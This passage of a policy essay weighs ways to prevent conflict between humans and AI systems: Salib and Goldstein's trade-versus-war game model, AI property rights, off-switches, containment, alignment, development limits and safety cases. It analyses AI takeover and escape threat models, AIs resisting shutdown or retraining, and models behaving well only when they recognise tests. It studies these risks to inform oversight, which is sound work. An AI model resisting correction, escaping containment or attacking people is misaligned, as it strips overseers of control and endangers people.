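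The matrix assumes that attacking is better than having to defend, that a successful attacker can use what the loser would have used, and that a two-sided war destroys more than a one-sided attack. If attackers usually lost or destroyed what they wanted to take, leaving the other side alone could be the better choice.

Some remedies do not work in this game. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, since it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be shut down is hard to make credible, because people could revoke it later. The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to attack, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case.

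### Small contracts in place of one large promise

Salib and Goldstein propose giving both sides something to lose. In their example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 from an honest exchange and 1 if they don't trade. Without a court, a cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so neither dares to go first. If a court can make the cheat pay, cheating brings only 2, and both prefer to keep the bargain.

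An AI could trade in the same way, for example by developing a vaccine in exchange for compute to use as it liked. A court can enforce a contract of this size, unlike a promise not to conquer the world. Both sides can also trade again after each exchange, whereas an attack ends trade permanently. At a gain of 3 per exchange, each side has gained 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking a peaceful opponent.

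Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade promotes peace, but the people studied could not copy themselves or expect to become far more capable than their trading partners.

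The model also leaves out the possibility that a side values later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But sometimes no number of exchanges would be enough. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each exchange that trade will end for good, perhaps because a new technology makes human work worthless to AIs. The expected number of exchanges is then 1,000, with a total value of 3,000, so an attack worth 5,000 is still the better choice even if trade could in principle continue forever. Trade is worth more only if the chance of its ending after each exchange is below about 0.06%.

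Profitable trade does not guarantee peace either. Each side still needs to trust the other, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. Suppose each side gets 6,000 from lasting trade and 1,000 if both attack, while a side that attacks when the other trades gets 5,000. If people think there is a 40% chance that the AIs will attack, trading is worth 0.6 × 6,000 = 3,600 to them on average. Attacking is worth 0.6 × 5,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 3,400, so trading is slightly better. If the chance of attack rises to 60%, trading is worth 2,400 and attacking is worth 2,600, so attacking is slightly better.

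| Value of lasting trade to each side | Trading is better if the chance of attack is below |
|---|---|
| 5,100 | 9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

Salib and Goldstein recognise that both peace and war are stable outcomes in their final model. They expect the gains from trade to be large, and they think granting rights would help bring about peace by showing the AIs that people intend to cooperate. An AI might still doubt that intention if its developers had deceived it in tests, as researchers sometimes do to see how a model behaves when it thinks no one is watching.

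### Giving resources to a competitor

One objection to giving AIs property rights is that they could use their earnings to buy compute, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein propose that the law should stop recognising the contracts and property of AIs that use their wealth to increase their ability to harm people. This would work against an AI that bought missiles, but it is harder to apply to compute, which an AI could use to design vaccines or to plan an attack.

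They also argue that a more powerful AI may still prefer trade to war. War is damaging even for the likely winner, and comparative advantage could give the AI a reason to keep paying people for simple tasks. But that pay might be too low to live on, and the reason for peace disappears if people can no longer offer anything useful to AIs.

Another of Salib and Goldstein's examples shows how growing power could cause trouble even while war remains wasteful. In it, war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from war on average, so both would accept any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

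If trade then makes the AIs rich enough to raise their chance of winning to 90%, war is worth 72% of the resources to them and 8% to people. A peaceful division is still possible, but people can no longer expect more than 28%. People who foresee this might prefer to attack early, while war is still worth 40% to them. The AIs might expect that and attack even earlier. The AIs could promise to let people keep a larger share later, but no court could enforce the promise once they were strong enough to ignore it.

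Lawful trade could harm people too, for example if AIs outbid them for farmland. A peace treaty with AIs would not prevent this, so people would still need taxes, land-use rules and some way to share the gains.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than Salib and Goldstein by proposing to give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and of the compute it needs to exist. If every copy had this right, an agent that made 1,000 copies of itself would create a claim to about 1,000 times as much compute. The law could give the right to the model as a whole, or require permission for each copy, but either way people would still have to control reproduction.

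The paper also argues that AIs with these rights would not quietly prepare a takeover, because they would need the legal system to protect them from one another as well as from people. This is plausible if many rival AIs have similar power. But Salib and Goldstein note that copies with identical goals might coordinate so well that they acted as one, and such a group would need less protection.

### Rights and the off-switch

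Suleyman thinks that an AI that believes it has rights will be much harder to interrupt or turn off. An AI that owned its weights might also be able to refuse retraining, which is how developers correct alignment mistakes. In their model, Salib and Goldstein count shutdown, retraining and total control as attacks, so a company that contained an AI completely would give it the reason to fight back that contracts are supposed to remove.

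Legal rights need not be absolute, however. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already balances one person's rights against other people's safety, and that it would pose no substantive obstacle to an off-switch. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it. A company could stop an agent at once and hold a hearing afterwards, much as police can arrest a suspect before a trial. If the agent won, the company would restart it from its saved state.

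This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. A court's approval doesn't make an agent cooperate with its own shutdown, and an agent that doubts the hearing will be fair still has a reason to escape first. Limited containment may be compatible with coexistence if the limits resemble those on people and companies. A spending cap that rises as an agent builds a good record gives it something to lose, while permanent confinement does not.

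*Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes giving AIs the autonomy they ask for, though it acknowledges that granting rights in response to signs of misalignment appears risky. Those rights would be especially hard to revoke. A government can widen an agent's rights gradually, but taking away its property later could provoke the conflict the rights were meant to prevent.

Coexistence still has one advantage if self-sovereign agents are already earning money outside anyone's control. At that point, alignment work at their original developer comes too late and a limit on new models does not affect them, but an offer of lawful work might still reach an agent that no one can find. The offer would not work on an agent whose goal rules out any bargain.

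### When one approach fails, will the next one hold?

People can combine these approaches. If alignment and containment each fail in 10% of cases, and the failures are independent, they fail together in 1% of cases. But an agent with bad goals is more likely than others to try to escape. If containment fails in half the cases where alignment does, they fail together in 5% of cases.

| | Alignment fails | Containment fails when alignment has failed | Both fail |
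|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Linked failures | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Linked failures, better alignment | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Linked failures, better containment of misaligned agents | 10% | 20% | 2% |

Ordinary tests might not reveal the link between alignment failures and containment failures. Suppose each fails in 10% of cases, and half of the containment failures involve misaligned agents. Containment then fails for 50% of misaligned agents but only about 5.6% of aligned ones. A tester who studied only well-aligned agents would see the lower rate and miss the higher one. Developers therefore need to test their barriers with agents that are trying to break them, as OpenAI did before it resumed training.

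Failures can also have a common cause. A company in a hurry may cut short both its alignment tests and its security checks. If it uses copies of one model to do work and to monitor that work, a flaw in the model can affect both. Separate teams, different monitoring models and barriers that do not rely on AI would make the failures more independent.

The number of developers matters as well. If 20 developers each have a 5% chance that both alignment and containment will fail, and their failures are independent, there is a 64% chance that this will happen to at least one of them. With five developers, the chance is about 23%. A treaty that limited who could train the most capable models could therefore reduce the danger even if it didn't make any developer more careful, but it would also concentrate power in the few developers it allowed.

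These approaches can support each other. Containment gives researchers a safer place to test alignment methods, and a pause in development gives them time to do it. Better-aligned agents are easier to contain because they are less likely to try to escape. But a pause would leave the same problems unsolved if companies used it only to market their current models, and strict confinement could undermine an offer to trade peacefully with the agents.

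Lawmakers could require developers to combine alignment and containment through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. OpenAI called for safety cases for advanced AI in September 2026.

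A developer could be required to make a safety case showing that its agent is unlikely to seek harm and that the agent could do little damage if it did. For the second claim, the developer would have to assume that alignment had failed and show that the barriers would still hold, so it could not use the same test results to support both claims. The reviewers would also need to be independent, because a company that had spent billions on a model would have a strong reason to find its own argument convincing.

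A safety case depends on the quality of its evidence. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, even extensive test results may be poor evidence that it is safe. Reviewers could then refuse permission, which would turn the safety case into a limit on development. A requirement for safety cases would also fail to reach developers who ignored the law and agents already released.

| Priority | What has to go right | Time it needs | How it can fail | Agents built by others |
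|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Containment** | Barriers hold against every agent, including ones that look for flaws | Days or weeks for first measures, then constant upkeep | An agent finds a route out, or its owner relaxes the limits to make it more useful | A company can contain only its own; laws can restrict some others |
| **Alignment** | Good behaviour carries over to new tasks and to agents more capable than their supervisors | Unknown | An agent passes its tests but pursues something else later | Good methods help only if others use them, though aligned agents could help with defence |
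| **Limits on development** | The main companies and governments agree, and inspectors can detect cheating | Months for a short pause, probably years for a treaty | Someone trains in secret, or the pause ends without better methods | Covers future agents wherever governments enforce it, but not existing ones |
| **Coexistence** | Both sides keep gaining more from trade than from conflict, and each trusts the other | Probably years of legal change | AIs grow strong enough to take what they want, or no longer need people | Can include agents without owners, if they want something people can offer |
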